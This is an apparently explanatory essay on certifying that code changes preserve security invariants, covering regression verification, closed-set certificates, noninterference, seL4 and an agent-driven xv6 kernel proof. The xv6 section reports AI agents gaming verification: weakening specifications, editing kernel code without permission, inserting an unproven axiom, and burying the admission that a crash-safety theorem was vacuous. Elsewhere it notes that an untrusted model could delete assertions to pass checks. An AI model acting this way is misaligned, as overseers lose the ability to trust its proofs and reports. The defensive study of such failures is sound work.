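The usual claim is *partial equivalence*. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, define two functions as partially equivalent if they return the same output whenever they receive the same input and both terminate. They describe how the tool RVT proves this from the bottom of the call graph upward. Once RVT has proved the old and new versions of a function equivalent, it replaces calls to either with the same *uninterpreted function*, a placeholder whose only known property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. RVT also turns loops into recursive functions and replaces the recursive calls with placeholders. This is a form of induction, since RVT assumes that the inner calls agree and proves that the function bodies then agree too. The remaining code has no loops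 or recursion, so an automatic checker can decide whether the outputs ever differ.

Partial equivalence does not establish that the old code was correct. Sayedoff and Strichman acknowledge that the previous version may have had the same problems. Even when the old code is safe, the comparison has to cover everything the policy covers. A comparison of return values alone would miss a new version that returns the same signature as before but also writes the key to a log. Strichman and Godlin leave open which variables a tool must track across versions to guarantee that an invariant of an early version survives.

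Termination leaves another gap. Suppose three versions of a program agree on every input except one, on which P₀ returns 0, P₁ runs forever and P₂ returns the key. P₁ is partially equivalent to both P₀ and P₂, because partial equivalence only compares outputs on inputs where both programs terminate. But P₀ and P₂ are not partially equivalent, so two certified changes have introduced a leak. *Proving mutual termination*, by Elenbogen, Katz and Strichman, gives proof rules for showing that two programs terminate on exactly the same inputs. Requiring this along with partial equivalence closes the gap.

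If the proof succeeds and the comparison covers what the policy needs, the project can skip some re-verification. In *Boost the Impact of Continuous Formal Verification in Industry*, Monteiro, Gadelha and Cordeiro (2019) propose skipping any function that is equivalent to its old version, along with the unchanged functions that depend on it. Their method first compares the structure of the source code, which catches simple renamings, and then tries a formal proof under a time limit. If time runs out, it treats the versions as different, which is the safe default. It then checks the changed functions using existing tests, with arbitrary inputs in place of fixed ones. This last step is not a complete proof, and Monteiro and colleagues say they still need to balance coverage against soundness.

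Equivalence is too strict for a change that is meant to alter behavior. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) therefore prove only that, for every input on which the old version satisfies a chosen property, the two versions agree on the part of the output that the property concerns. In their example, a function should shrink a box by two units in each dimension, but the old version does not shrink the height. The new version corrects this, and the only caller reads just the width. A language model proposes a contract for the old function that specifies the width and leaves the height unconstrained. A verifier confirms that the old function obeys the contract, then checks the new function against it.

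The model does not have to be trusted, because the verifier rejects a wrong contract. A contract whose precondition can never hold would pass without testing anything, so the tool reports that case as inconclusive. Charalambous and colleagues report that their tool gave no false proofs of equivalence on EqBench-C, a benchmark of program pairs, and that it found nine pairs wrongly labeled equivalent in the benchmark.

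The guarantee excludes inputs on which the old version already violated the property, and it doesn't rule out a change that makes the program run forever. It also depends on which code calls the function. If another branch adds a caller that reads the height, the certificate for the corrected function does not cover that caller.

### Proving that a new version adds no failures

A security policy usually allows a program's behavior to change as long as the program does nothing forbidden. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) compares two versions of a program only by their assertions, which are conditions that must hold at certain points in the code. A new procedure p₂ has a *differential error* with respect to the old procedure p₁ if, on some input, p₁ can finish with every assertion satisfied and p₂ can finish with one violated. If there is no such input,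 p₂ is *relatively correct*.

To check this, they replace each assertion with code that sets a variable, ok, to false when the condition fails. An ordinary verifier then examines a single program that runs both versions:

assume that p₁ and p₂ receive the same input
run p₁, then run p₂
assert ok₁ ⇒ ok₂

The relative claim can be much easier to prove. To show that a string-copying routine never accesses memory outside its buffers, someone must describe the size of the buffers, relate it to the routine's inputs and find an invariant for the loop. Lahiri and colleagues instead put the assertion Valid(address) before every memory access and leave Valid undefined. The verifier can then prove that the new routine accesses only addresses that the old one accessed, without a specification of which addresses are inside the buffers. If the old routine read out of bounds, the new one may too.

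In a test on 127 versions of seven C programs, an ordinary check of the procedures affected by each change gave null-pointer warnings for 110 versions, while the modular differential check gave them for 50. The researchers unrolled each loop only twice, so the experiment measures how many warnings a developer would see and does not prove the programs relatively correct.

An untrusted author could exploit a single ok variable that covers all assertions. If the old version violates any assertion on some input, the check places no limit on what the new version does with that input. For example, if the signing service fails an assertion unrelated to security when it receives a malformed request, a change that makes it return the key in response to that request could still count as relatively correct. Checking the security assertions separately from the others prevents this. The definition also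 ignores runs that never finish, so a version that hangs can break the chain here as well.

Verification modulo versions carries assumptions from the old version of a program to the new one. *Verification Modulo Versions*, by Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, distinguishes two types. A *necessary* condition holds in every successful run of the old program, and a *sufficient* condition guarantees that every run succeeds. If the old program calls a function g and asserts that the result y is positive, then y > 0 is a necessary condition. The new program asserts y > 0 if y is odd and y > 1 if y is even. Assuming y > 0, both assertions hold, because a positive even number is at least 2.

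A new program is provably correct relative to the old one if it has no failing run under the old program's necessary conditions. This means it requires nothing from its surroundings beyond what the old program's successful runs already had. The old program's sufficient conditions are useful for finding bugs. If the new program fails under them, the change has introduced a regression.

The method assumes that y > 0 without requiring a proof that g's code ensures it. This is reasonable for an external library whose code the analyzer cannot see. But if g is in the same repository and a change makes it return −1, the check on the caller still assumes a positive result. A project that wants to use this check in a chain of certificates has to require a proof that g meets the condition.

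In the three largest projects of ActorFx, an open-source framework, the inherited conditions removed 72.6 percent of the warnings for the newer version, from 826 to 226. Logozzo and colleagues then added 153 contracts in a couple of hours and eliminated the remaining warnings, finding some bugs in the process. Methods that are new in the later version inherit no conditions.

In a second codebase, some assertions counted as relatively verified because the new version had deleted the lines containing them. That is acceptable when the developer is trusted, but an untrusted model could delete an assertion to pass the check. This is another reason to prevent the model from editing the policy.

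Many commercial analyzers offer a cruder comparison, which hides any warning that matches one from the previous version. Logozzo and colleagues show how this can fail in a simple version that matches warnings by line number. If someone inserts a faulty assertion just above an old one, the tool hides the new warning and reports the old one again.

### Small leaks add up

Some policies allow a limited leak through *declassification*, an explicit permission for some secret-dependent data to leave the protected region. Suppose the project allows each change to reveal at most one bit of the signing key. The first change publishes the first bit, the second publishes the second, and so on. After 128 changes, the service publishes an entire 128-bit key, although every change stayed within its limit.

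Let L(P) be the number of key bits that an observer of version P can learn. Each certificate proves L(Pᵢ) ≤ L(Pᵢ₋₁) + 1, and the chain therefore proves only L(Pₙ) ≤ L(P₀) + n. The bound grows with every change. To keep it fixed, the project needs a cumulative budget b. Each certificate states an amount eᵢ and proves L(Pᵢ) ≤ L(Pᵢ₋₁) + eᵢ, and the project accepts the change only if

L(P₀) + e₁ + … + eᵢ ≤ b.

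The producer has to measure each amount against the version immediately before the change. In the earlier example, one change published s ⊕ r and another published r, where s is the secret bit and r is a random bit. Each change reveals nothing about s when measured against their common base, so the project would record a total of zero. But whichever change comes second reveals one bit when measured against the version that already includes the first.

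The budget must be far smaller than the key. If an attacker knows 100 of the 128 bits, about 268 million possibilities remain, which a computer can try quickly. The budget must also cover every run that uses the same key. A single change that reveals a different bit in each report gives away the whole key in 128 reports. Removing the leaking code does not restore the budget for that key, because observers keep what they have learned.

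### Binding the certificate to the merged result

A relative certificate must name its base version, the resulting tree (the complete set of files after the change), the policy, and the versions of the tools that produced and checked the evidence. Version-control systems such as Git identify a tree by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so the project can detect a difference in any file.

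If a certificate names the base, the project can tell whether the main branch has moved since the producer wrote the proof. Naming the resulting tree as well ties the proof to the code the project will use. The project should apply the change itself and compare the hash of the result with the one in the certificate. Cargo vet deals with a similar problem. Mozilla warns that the code in a crate's public repository may not match the package on crates.io, so the tool directs auditors to the published package.

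The policy and tool versions ensure that Sat has the same meaning in every link. If a new release of the data-flow graph extractor recognizes a type of edge that the previous release missed, the earlier certificates prove nothing about those edges. The project then needs a new whole-codebase certificate before it can continue the chain.

Even if two certificates have correct names, they don't show that their changes are safe together. The leak through the cache is an example of what developers call a *semantic merge conflict*, in which changes combine without a textual conflict but produce a faulty program. In a simpler case, one branch renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. Each branch compiles, but the merged program doesn't.

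A *merge queue* catches such conflicts. It puts approved changes in order, builds the version that merging each one would produce, and runs the checks on that version before updating the main branch. If A is ahead of B, the queue first builds P + A, which passes. It then builds P + A + B, finds the path from key to send, and rejects B. If B is ahead, the queue rejects A instead. The order determines which contributor must revise their change, but the leak stays out of the main branch either way.

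To save time, a queue may check P + A + B before it has merged A. If A then fails some other test and is removed, the result for B concerns a version that the project will never use, and the queue has to check P + B. The queue must move the main branch to the certified tree only if the branch is still at the named base, and it must compare and update in one indivisible step so that no other merge can happen in between.

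## Proving an invariant of the whole codebase

A merge queue builds each merged version before the main branch moves to it, so a project can require a certificate for that version. A whole-codebase certificate proves Sat(P) for the complete program P without assuming anything about an earlier version. Its contents depend on the kind of invariant; for reachability, a list of nodes is enough.

### Closed sets

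A single path proves that a leak is possible. To prove that no path exists, the producer can supply a *closed set*, a set of nodes that no edge leaves. A set C certifies a reachability invariant if it meets three conditions:

1. Every source is in C.
2. For every edge x→y, if x is in C, then y is in C.
3. No sink is in C.

To see why this is sound, suppose C meets the conditions and some path x₀→x₁→…→xₙ leads from a source to a sink. By condition 1, x₀ is in C. By condition 2, each later node on the path is also in C, including xₙ. But xₙ is a sink, which contradicts condition 3, so no such path exists.

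For the base version of the signing service, the certificate is the set {key, sign}. It contains the source, key, and excludes send. It is closed because the edge key→sign stays inside it and the other two edges start outside it. After A and B are merged, no certificate exists, because any closed set that contains key must also contain cache, then report, then send.

Whenever the policy holds, some closed set proves it, because the nodes reachable from the sources meet all three conditions. Those nodes form the smallest certificate. The largest contains every node from which no path leads to a sink, which in the base version is {key, sign, cache}. Unlike the smallest, it allows the unused cache to hold the key, which matters once somebody changes the code.

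The certificate takes one bit per node, and the checker looks at each edge once. A full search of the graph takes about as long as this check, so for a graph of ordinary size the consumer could run the search instead. The checker for a closed set is a little simpler than the search, since it needs no queue and can examine the edges in any order.

Closed sets are more useful when the graph is too large to search. Appel and Felten call a machine state safe if every state reachable from it has a legal next step, and they encode a policy by making forbidden reads and writes illegal steps. Each node in this graph is one possible state of the registers and memory. There are too many nodes to list, but a formula can describe a closed set of them, and a proof can show that every step from a state satisfying the formula leads to another such state. A formula with this property is called an inductive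 invariant. Proofs about entire operating systems also use inductive invariants.

A proof about a graph extracted from a program holds for the program only if the graph has an edge for every flow the program can perform.

### What each package can do

For a capability invariant that counts indirect use, the analysis has to work out what each function can do through the functions it calls. Let direct(f) be the sensitive operations that f performs itself. Then

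cap(f) = direct(f) ∪ cap(g₁) ∪ … ∪ cap(gₖ),

where g₁ to gₖ are the functions that f can call. To compute the smallest sets that satisfy these equations, an analysis starts with the direct operations and passes each function's set to its callers until no set grows. This also works for functions that call each other in a loop.

A certificate stores the resulting set S(f) for every function f. The checker confirms that S(f) contains direct(f) and the stored set of every function that f can call, and that the policy permits everything in S(f). Suppose the report component's function format calls upload, which opens a network connection. Then S(upload) must contain "network", and so must S(format). If the policy bars the report component from the network, the checker rejects the program. The functions whose stored sets lack a given item, such as "network", form a closed set in the call graph,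 because they can call only functions whose stored sets also lack it.

Google's *capslock* (2025) does this kind of analysis for packages in the Go programming language. It traces calls from a package, directly or through its dependencies, to privileged operations in Go's standard library. A companion command lists the capabilities that a package gained between two revisions of a repository. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2 percent of version updates introduce a new capability, few enough that a project could investigate each one. They also found that 9 percent of Go packages have an indirect dependency that uses os/exec, the library for running other programs. A tool from git-pkgs stores Capslock's results in a lock file and fails the build if the set of capabilities changes.

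Comparing capabilities would not catch the leak in the signing service. Changes A and B only move data within memory, and the service could already write to the network, so the merged program has no capability that the base version lacked. Protecting the key also requires the data-flow invariant.

Capslock cannot follow every call. Google lists several places where the analysis stops, including native code called from Go and code that uses unsafe pointers, which can bypass Go's type system. Capslock reports each of these as a separate capability. A proof has to assume that such code can do anything, which can make a policy hard to satisfy. When Google ran Capslock on Capslock's own code, it found unsafe pointers, running other programs and calls that the tool could not analyze, so a strict policy would reject Capslock until someone had dealt with those calls.

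The results also apply to only one build. McClintock and Dethridge warn that functions compiled only for a particular operating system may be missing from the reports. A capability certificate must therefore specify the build configuration, and a project that ships for three operating systems needs a certificate for each.

### Proofs and bug finders

An analysis is *sound* if, whenever it reports no violation, the program has none. Only a sound analysis can produce a certificate. Bug finders are often unsound by design, because developers stop reading a tool's reports if too many are false alarms. These tools may skip calls they cannot resolve, follow loops for only a few iterations, or look for only some types of bug, as Facebook's analyzer Infer does. They can still find many real bugs, but an empty report does not prove that the program has no violations.

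The difference shows when a tool cannot trace a call. Suppose the report component looks up a function in a table at run time and calls it. A bug finder may ignore the call. graded, a tool that checks which effects a function can have, does the opposite, according to its *Limitations*. It assigns the effect "Unknown" to any function value it cannot trace, and "Unknown" exceeds any specific limit the developer has set. The developer then has to annotate the function or relax the limit. An annotation written by an untrusted model would need its own proof, because the model could otherwise declare the unknown function harmless.

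### Rights that spread while a program runs

A call graph is finite and fixed for each version of the code. The problem becomes harder if components can create other components and pass rights to them at run time. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models this problem with a table that has a row for each subject, such as a user or process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands test for certain rights and then add or delete rights, subjects or objects. The safety question is whether a subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object.

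They proved that no algorithm answers this question for every system of commands. The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer. Cells on the diagonal represent the machine's tape, with one right for each symbol, and further rights mark the machine's position and state. A command carries out each step, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. A chosen right appears in the table if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm for the safety question would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

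Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the question stays undecidable even if commands can never delete anything. It becomes decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original proof of how hard this restricted case is, and gave a corrected proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which finding the answer takes only linear time. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* introduces the subject with this contrast. In their *take-grant model*, the rules for passing on rights are fixed. If node x has the right t over node y, x can take any right y has. If x has the right g over y, x can give y any right x has. A node can also create new nodes and hold both rights over them.

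Suppose every node can apply these rules. Then x can obtain a right r over z exactly if x is connected to some node that already has r over z by a chain of t and g edges, whichever way the edges point. The direction does not matter because two nodes can cooperate to get around it. For example, let y have t over x and r over z. To pass r to x, the nodes take four steps:

1. x creates a node v, over which it has t and g.
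2. y takes from x the right g over v.
3. y uses g to give v the right r over z.
4. x takes r over z from v.

A similar sequence works for the other edge types, so one search of the graph answers the question. A closed set works here too, provided no t or g edge crosses its boundary in either direction. If x is in such a set and no member starts with r over z, x can never obtain r over z.

Proof-carrying code only partly avoids the undecidability result. The consumer only has to check a proof, but some safe systems will have none. If a right can leak, trying every sequence of commands will eventually reveal it. If every safe system had a proof, trying every possible proof would eventually confirm safety. Running both searches in parallel would then determine whether a right can leak, but Harrison and colleagues showed that no procedure can do this for every system. A project that lets an untrusted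 model write the rules for delegating rights will therefore sometimes reject safe code. It can avoid this by setting the rules itself and choosing ones for which safety is decidable.

### Labels and noninterference

Noninterference compares pairs of runs, so it might seem to require an analysis of every pair. Volpano, Smith and Irvine showed in 1996 that a type system can prove it by examining each statement once. Every variable has a fixed label, L for public or H for secret. An expression is secret if it contains any secret variable. The checker also keeps a label called pc, which is secret inside any branch or loop whose condition is secret. An equivalent form of their rules is:

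- **Assignment.** The statement x := e is allowed if x is secret, or if e and pc are both public.
- **Branching.** In "if e then c₁ else c₂", the checker examines c₁ and c₂ with pc set to secret if e is secret, and otherwise leaves pc as it was.
- **Loops.** In "while e do c", the checker treats c in the same way as a branch.
- **Sequence.** In "c₁; c₂", the checker examines both parts with the same pc.

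The assignment rule stops direct copying of the key to a public variable. The branching rule is needed for programs like this one, where status is public:

status := 0
if the first digit of key is even then status := 1

This is the leak described earlier, which a record of copying does not show. The condition is secret, so pc is secret inside the branch, and the checker rejects the assignment to status.

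The theorem concerns two runs of a program that passes the check. If both runs start with the same public values and both finish, they end with the same public values, even if their secret variables started with different values. The proof uses two facts. A public expression contains no secret variables, so it has the same value in both runs as long as the public variables agree. Code that passes with pc set to secret never changes a public variable, because the assignment rule forbids it.

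The theorem follows by induction on the execution of the program. An assignment to a public variable stores the value of a public expression, which is the same in both runs, and an assignment to a secret variable doesn't change any public variable. For a sequence, the argument applies to c₁ and then to c₂. If the condition of a branch is public, both runs take the same branch. If it is secret, they may take different branches, but neither branch can change a public variable. A loop with a public condition repeats the same number of times in both runs, and the body of a loop with a secret condition can change only secret variables.

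The certificate is the list of labels, and the secret variables form a closed set. The graph for this set needs edges for more than copying, because each variable in a condition has an edge to every variable that the program assigns under that condition. In the signing service, change A requires the cache to be secret and change B requires it to be public, so no labeling of the merged program satisfies both.

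The theorem applies only to runs that finish, so a program can pass the check and still leak a bit by looping forever when the bit is 1. A stricter rule closes this gap by forbidding loops wherever the condition or pc is secret. The check also doesn't cover running time. It rejects harmless programs, such as one that publishes the key multiplied by zero, and would even reject publishing a signature, which depends on the key by design. The project has to permit that flow through declassification, and an untrusted model must not be able to add such permissions.

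### The seL4 proof

Fixed labels suit a kernel poorly because the same kernel variable may serve a secret program at one moment and a public one the next. Researchers have therefore used general-purpose logics to prove information-flow security for kernels. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to basic services such as memory protection and message passing. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented what they believe is the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. The proof covers 8,830 lines of C.

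They proved a variant of *intransitive noninterference*, which restricts the routes that information can take. NICTA's *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013) gives the example of a system with partitions for the internet, a malware filter, auditing and work. An intransitive policy can allow information to flow from the internet to the filter and from the filter to work, but not directly from the internet to work.

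Murray and colleagues first proved noninterference for an abstract specification of the kernel, then carried it over to the C code using an existing proof that the code refines the specification. Because refinement can destroy noninterference, they used a strict form of the property that refinement preserves, and removed choices the specification had left open.

The refinement proof took more work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) put it at about 20 person-years, including tool development, and assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so the result relies less on the compiler. The information-flow proof does not cover leaks through timing.

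### The xv6 project

AI agents have since produced a whole-system proof of comparable scale for a different property. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify the 6,657 lines of C and assembly in the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. The xv6 proof covers multiple cores, interrupts, devices that write to memory, and power failures. The verified seL4 kernel, by contrast, runs on a single core and checks for interrupts at only a few points, and its proof leaves out devices that access memory directly.

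The theorem is about the initial disk image and the kernel's compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The kernel's invariants hold in every execution of the machine model, including after any number of power failures. A further result covers the shell and several other programs. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors.

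The development took 102 days and contains about 1.6 million lines for the Rocq proof assistant, roughly 240 for every line of kernel code. Tools generated about a fifth of these lines, and the agents wrote the rest. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers. Their expertise was essential, and one of them, Kaashoek, is a creator of xv6. The agents were poor at finding suitable abstractions and at organizing proofs about concurrent code. Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers discarded its work and restarted it with a more precise goal.

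#### How the parts fit together

Each kernel function F has four main files:

- **SpecF** contains the function's specification.
- **CodeF** describes its machine instructions.
- **ProofF** proves that the instructions meet the specification, assuming that the functions F calls meet theirs.
- **LinkF** replaces those assumptions with the proofs for the called functions.

The links eventually lead to a proof about the code at the address where the processor starts. This applies the contract method to a complete system. Linking also detects proofs that relied on an outdated specification. Keeping specifications and proofs in separate files also made it clear to the agents what they could edit. Early in the project, the two shared a file, and agents often weakened a specification to make its proof easier.

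Proving the final theorem also exposed a conflict between two parts that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had each proved correct. As with changes A and B, checking each part separately had not revealed the error. The kernel's messages and user programs' output went to the same serial port, but the two paths did not coordinate their access. Each proof assumed exclusive ownership of the port's output buffer, so the attempt to combine them failed. If the two paths had run at the same time, they could have overfilled the buffer.

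The project found 11 bugs in xv6 in total, including some that could crash the kernel.

#### Repairing the proof after a change

Even a small change to the source code can move instructions and addresses throughout the binary, which breaks proofs about functions that nobody has edited. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent repaired all the proofs each time they changed and recompiled the kernel. Across the 25 of 26 updates they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, after a change that added a check to the C code and so altered a specification as well as many addresses. The project's own researchers made these changes, so the figures may not apply to a repository where many contributors change specifications at once.

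#### An added axiom and a vacuous theorem

One function, ialloc, reserves an *inode*, the record that describes a file on disk. Its proof had to show that no other process could interfere with the inode while ialloc held no lock. The agent could not prove this. In one attempt it changed the kernel's source code instead, which the researchers noticed because the agent lacked permission to update the official repository. In another attempt it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof.

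Rocq would have accepted the resulting theorem, but the project's automated checks also listed every axiom the theorem depended on, including the new one. The proof had failed because of a bug in another kernel function, iput. That function marked an inode as free before giving up its own reference to it, so a second process could claim the inode too early. After the researchers corrected iput, the agent completed the proof without the axiom. Any project that accepts proofs from an untrusted model needs to list the axioms they depend on and must reject any it has not approved in advance.

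The other failure, which the list of axioms could not have exposed, was in a theorem the agents had proved about crash safety, the property that the file system survives a power failure. The theorem assumed that every reboot began with a fresh copy of the original disk image instead of the disk as the crash left it, so it established nothing about recovery. An agent had recorded this in one bullet point of a long design document that the researchers had not read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the unfinished work was complete. Because the proof was valid, only someone who understood the theorem's statement could have seen that it was the wrong one to prove.

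People therefore still have to read the final statement and the definitions behind it. For the theorem about console output, these definitions are 4,627 lines long, not counting the processor model, which adds about 21,000. That is far less than 1.6 million, but still a lot to review. The processor model can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared it with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor in 77 tests, and found 35 discrepancies. Their first model assumed that all cores see writes to memory in a single order. The tests showed that this was false, so they had to change the model and revise the proofs.

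The xv6 theorems guarantee that an arbitrary user program cannot corrupt the kernel. They do not include noninterference, so one process might still learn another's data. If the signing service ran on the verified kernel, the proof would not rule out another process obtaining its key.

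## Updating the proof after each merge

A merge usually changes a few edges of a large graph. Checking a closed set from scratch re-examines every edge, although the previous check covered nearly all of them. If the project keeps the closed set from the last accepted version, it can check only what the merge changed.

### The update rule for closed sets

Let C be a closed set that certifies version P, and suppose a merge adds edges but doesn't change which nodes are sources or sinks. No old edge leaves C, so C certifies the new version exactly when no new edge leaves it either. For each new edge x→y, the checker tests whether x is in C and y is not. With one stored bit per node, each test takes a fixed amount of time, however large the codebase is.

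If a new edge x→y does leave C, the policy may still hold, but the old certificate no longer proves it. The checker then tries to grow the set:

1. Add y to C.
2. Follow every edge out of y, old or new, and add any node that is not yet in C. Do the same for each added node.
3. If this adds a sink, reject the merge. If it ends without adding one, store the larger set as the new certificate.

For the base version of the signing service, the stored set is {key, sign}. As with the merge queue, the checker rejects whichever change comes second:

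| Order | New edge | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | key→cache | adds cache, which has no outgoing edges | accepts A and stores {key, sign, cache} |
| then B | cache→report | adds report, then send | rejects B |
| B first | cache→report | nothing, since the edge starts outside the set | accepts B and keeps {key, sign} |
| then A | key→cache | adds cache, report, then send | rejects A |

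Growing the set gives the right answer if C is the smallest closed set, which contains only the nodes reachable from the sources. Adding edges removes no paths, so every node in C is still reachable, and so is every node that the growth adds. *Scaling Inter-procedural Dataflow Analysis on the Cloud* (2024) proves the same for monotone dataflow analyses, which compute facts about each point in a program. When the program's graph only gains edges, restarting the analysis from its old result gives the same result as starting from nothing. In a series of merges that only add edges, each node enters C at most once, so all the growing together takes no longer than one search of the final graph.

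Starting from a larger closed set than necessary can cause a false rejection. If the project stores the largest one for the base version, {key, sign, cache}, and B arrives first, B adds the edge cache→report, which leaves the set. The set then grows until it includes send, even though base + B is safe. When an oversized set reaches a sink, the checker should therefore search again from the sources before rejecting the change. Here the new search finds {key, sign}, so B passes.

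The rule assumes that the checker has a complete list of new edges, which can be hard to obtain because a change can add an edge that starts in code nobody edited. Suppose the report component calls a function named load through an interface, and the codebase has one implementation of it. A change adds a second implementation, which returns the key. The old call can now reach the new function, so the key can flow into reports even though the report component's file hasn't changed. A tool that looked for new edges only in the edited lines of existing files would miss this one. The extractor has to compare the complete graphs of the two versions or work out which old calls the new code can affect. The check on the closed set takes time proportional to the change in the graph, but extracting that change may take longer.

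### Certificates as fixed points

A closed set is a simple example of a more general kind of certificate. In abstraction-carrying code, a form of proof-carrying code, the certificate is the result of a program analysis that goes through the program repeatedly, collecting facts, until another pass adds nothing. This result is called a *fixed point*. Albert, Arenas and Puebla, in *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code*, point out that the producer may need many passes to find a fixed point, while the consumer can check it in a single pass. The consumer then confirms that the facts imply the safety policy.

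For reachability, let S be the set of sources and define

F(X) = S ∪ {y : x→y for some x in X}.

The nodes reachable from the sources form the smallest set X such that F(X) = X. A closed set that contains every source satisfies the weaker condition F(X) ⊆ X, which is enough for a proof.

Albert and colleagues extend the scheme to programs that change. After validating the first version, the consumer stores the program, the table of facts, and a second table that records which facts depend on which others. For an update, the producer sends the diff and an incremental certificate, which contains only the entries of the new fact table that are new or different. The consumer then does the following:

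1. Apply the diff to its own copy of the program.
2. Recheck the stored entries for each function that the diff edits.
3. Wherever an entry's answer has changed, recheck the entries that depend on it, and continue until no unchecked entry depends on a changed answer.
4. Remove entries that the program no longer needs, and store the updated program and tables.

Their example is a logic program, in which each rule gives one way to establish a statement. The statement app(X, Y, Z) means that Z is the list X followed by the list Y, and rev(X, Y) means that Y is the list X reversed. The rules for rev use app. The analysis tracks which lists are fully known, with no undetermined parts. Its table has two entries. After app succeeds, Z is fully known exactly when X and Y both are. After rev succeeds, Y is fully known exactly when X is.

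One update adds two rules to app for short lists. They don't change either entry, so the incremental certificate is empty. The consumer rechecks app, gets the same answer and so doesn't recheck rev. Another update replaces all the rules for app with a version that accepts only lists of the letter a. This changes the answer for app, because all three lists are now fully known whenever it succeeds. The dependency table shows that rev relies on app, so the consumer also rechecks rev and confirms that both of its lists are now fully known.

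### Additions, deletions and replacements

Adding a rule to a program can invalidate the old certificate, because the rule may produce an answer that the table does not cover. The new table then has to cover both the old answers and the new ones.

For deletions, Albert and colleagues argue that the consumer needs no new certificate, because the old table covers the contribution of every rule and so still covers the rules that remain. They also say the old table is still a fixed point, which is not always true. If the signing service has merged A and then removes the edge key→cache, F({key, sign, cache}) is {key, sign}, which is smaller than the stored set. The old certificate is still valid, though, because their checker rejects a certificate only when it computes an answer that goes beyond the stored one.

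The old certificate becomes imprecise as the code changes. After the service stops copying the key into the cache, the stored set {key, sign, cache} still includes the cache. If B now arrives, the checker follows the flow from cache to report to send, adds both to the set, and rejects B even though it is safe. A project that never shrinks its certificate will reject more and more safe code, because the set contains every place the key has ever been able to reach.

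Shrinking the set is harder than growing it. When the edge key→cache disappears, the checker can't simply remove cache, because another path may still lead there. Counting the edges that enter each node doesn't work either. If the cache and a backup copy data to each other, each has an incoming edge from the other, so both counts stay above zero after the last edge from the key is gone. A safe method is to remove every node that the deleted edge could have helped to reach, except the sources, and then search again from the nodes that remain. García-Contreras, Morales and Hermenegildo (2018) take a similar approach in *Incrementalizing Context-sensitive Analyses for Modularized Programs*. Their incremental analysis discards the results that depended on deleted code and recomputes them. They note that the analysis would still be correct without discarding anything, but its results could become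 very inaccurate.

A replacement deletes some rules and adds others. The new facts may be more precise than the old ones, less precise, or not comparable with them. A certificate that combines the old and new ones can fail the policy even when each satisfies it alone. Albert and colleagues trace this to policies that allow alternatives. Suppose a policy lets a function return 0 or 2 but never 1, and the analysis stores the range of possible results. If the old version always returns 0 and the new version always returns 2, the smallest range that covers both is 0 to 2. That range includes 1, so the combined certificate fails although both versions comply.

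Closed sets can fail in a similar way. Suppose the service has merged A, and one change removes key→cache and adds cache→report. The new version is safe and has the certificate {key, sign}. Its union with the old certificate is {key, sign, cache}, which is not closed, because cache→report leaves it. Albert and colleagues suggest that a checker can split a replacement into an addition and a deletion. For a reachability invariant, the checker has to process the deletion first and shrink the set before it considers the new edges. If it processes the addition first, it examines an intermediate program that leaks the key.

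### Deleting a check adds a path

Deleting a complete rule from a logic program is harmless. Each rule is one way to reach a conclusion, so removing it can only remove conclusions. This reasoning does not extend to deleted lines in a diff.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give an example of what can go wrong. A web application returns an invoice when a user requests it by number. The user has to be logged in, and the database query has to confirm that the invoice belongs to the user's account. A diff that only deletes the ownership check lets any logged-in user read any invoice.

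This can be expressed as a reachability invariant on the graph of *unguarded* executions, which has an edge for each step the program can take without passing the ownership check. The source is the arrival of a request, and the sink is the return of an invoice. Before the change, the graph has the edge request→handler but no edge from handler to invoice, because that step requires the check, so the set {request, handler} is closed. Deleting the check adds the edge handler→invoice, which leaves the set and ends at the sink. The update rule therefore rejects the change, provided the checker works from the graph and not from the plus and minus signs in the diff.

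The same example in a logic program shows why Albert and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with this. A rule might read:

show(U, X) if loggedin(U) and owner(U, X)

Deleting the whole rule stops anyone from seeing an invoice through it, but deleting only owner(U, X) leaves a more permissive rule. Their definitions treat the second edit as removing one rule and adding another, so the consumer has to check the new rule.

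Even deleting a whole rule is safe only because their rules contain no negation. Suppose the application shows an invoice to anyone who is *not* on a list of blocked users. Deleting a rule that puts someone on that list then gives that person access.

Other deletions, such as removing the line that erases a key from memory, can also add edges. In an object-oriented language, deleting a method that overrides an inherited one sends calls to the inherited method, which may do something the policy forbids.

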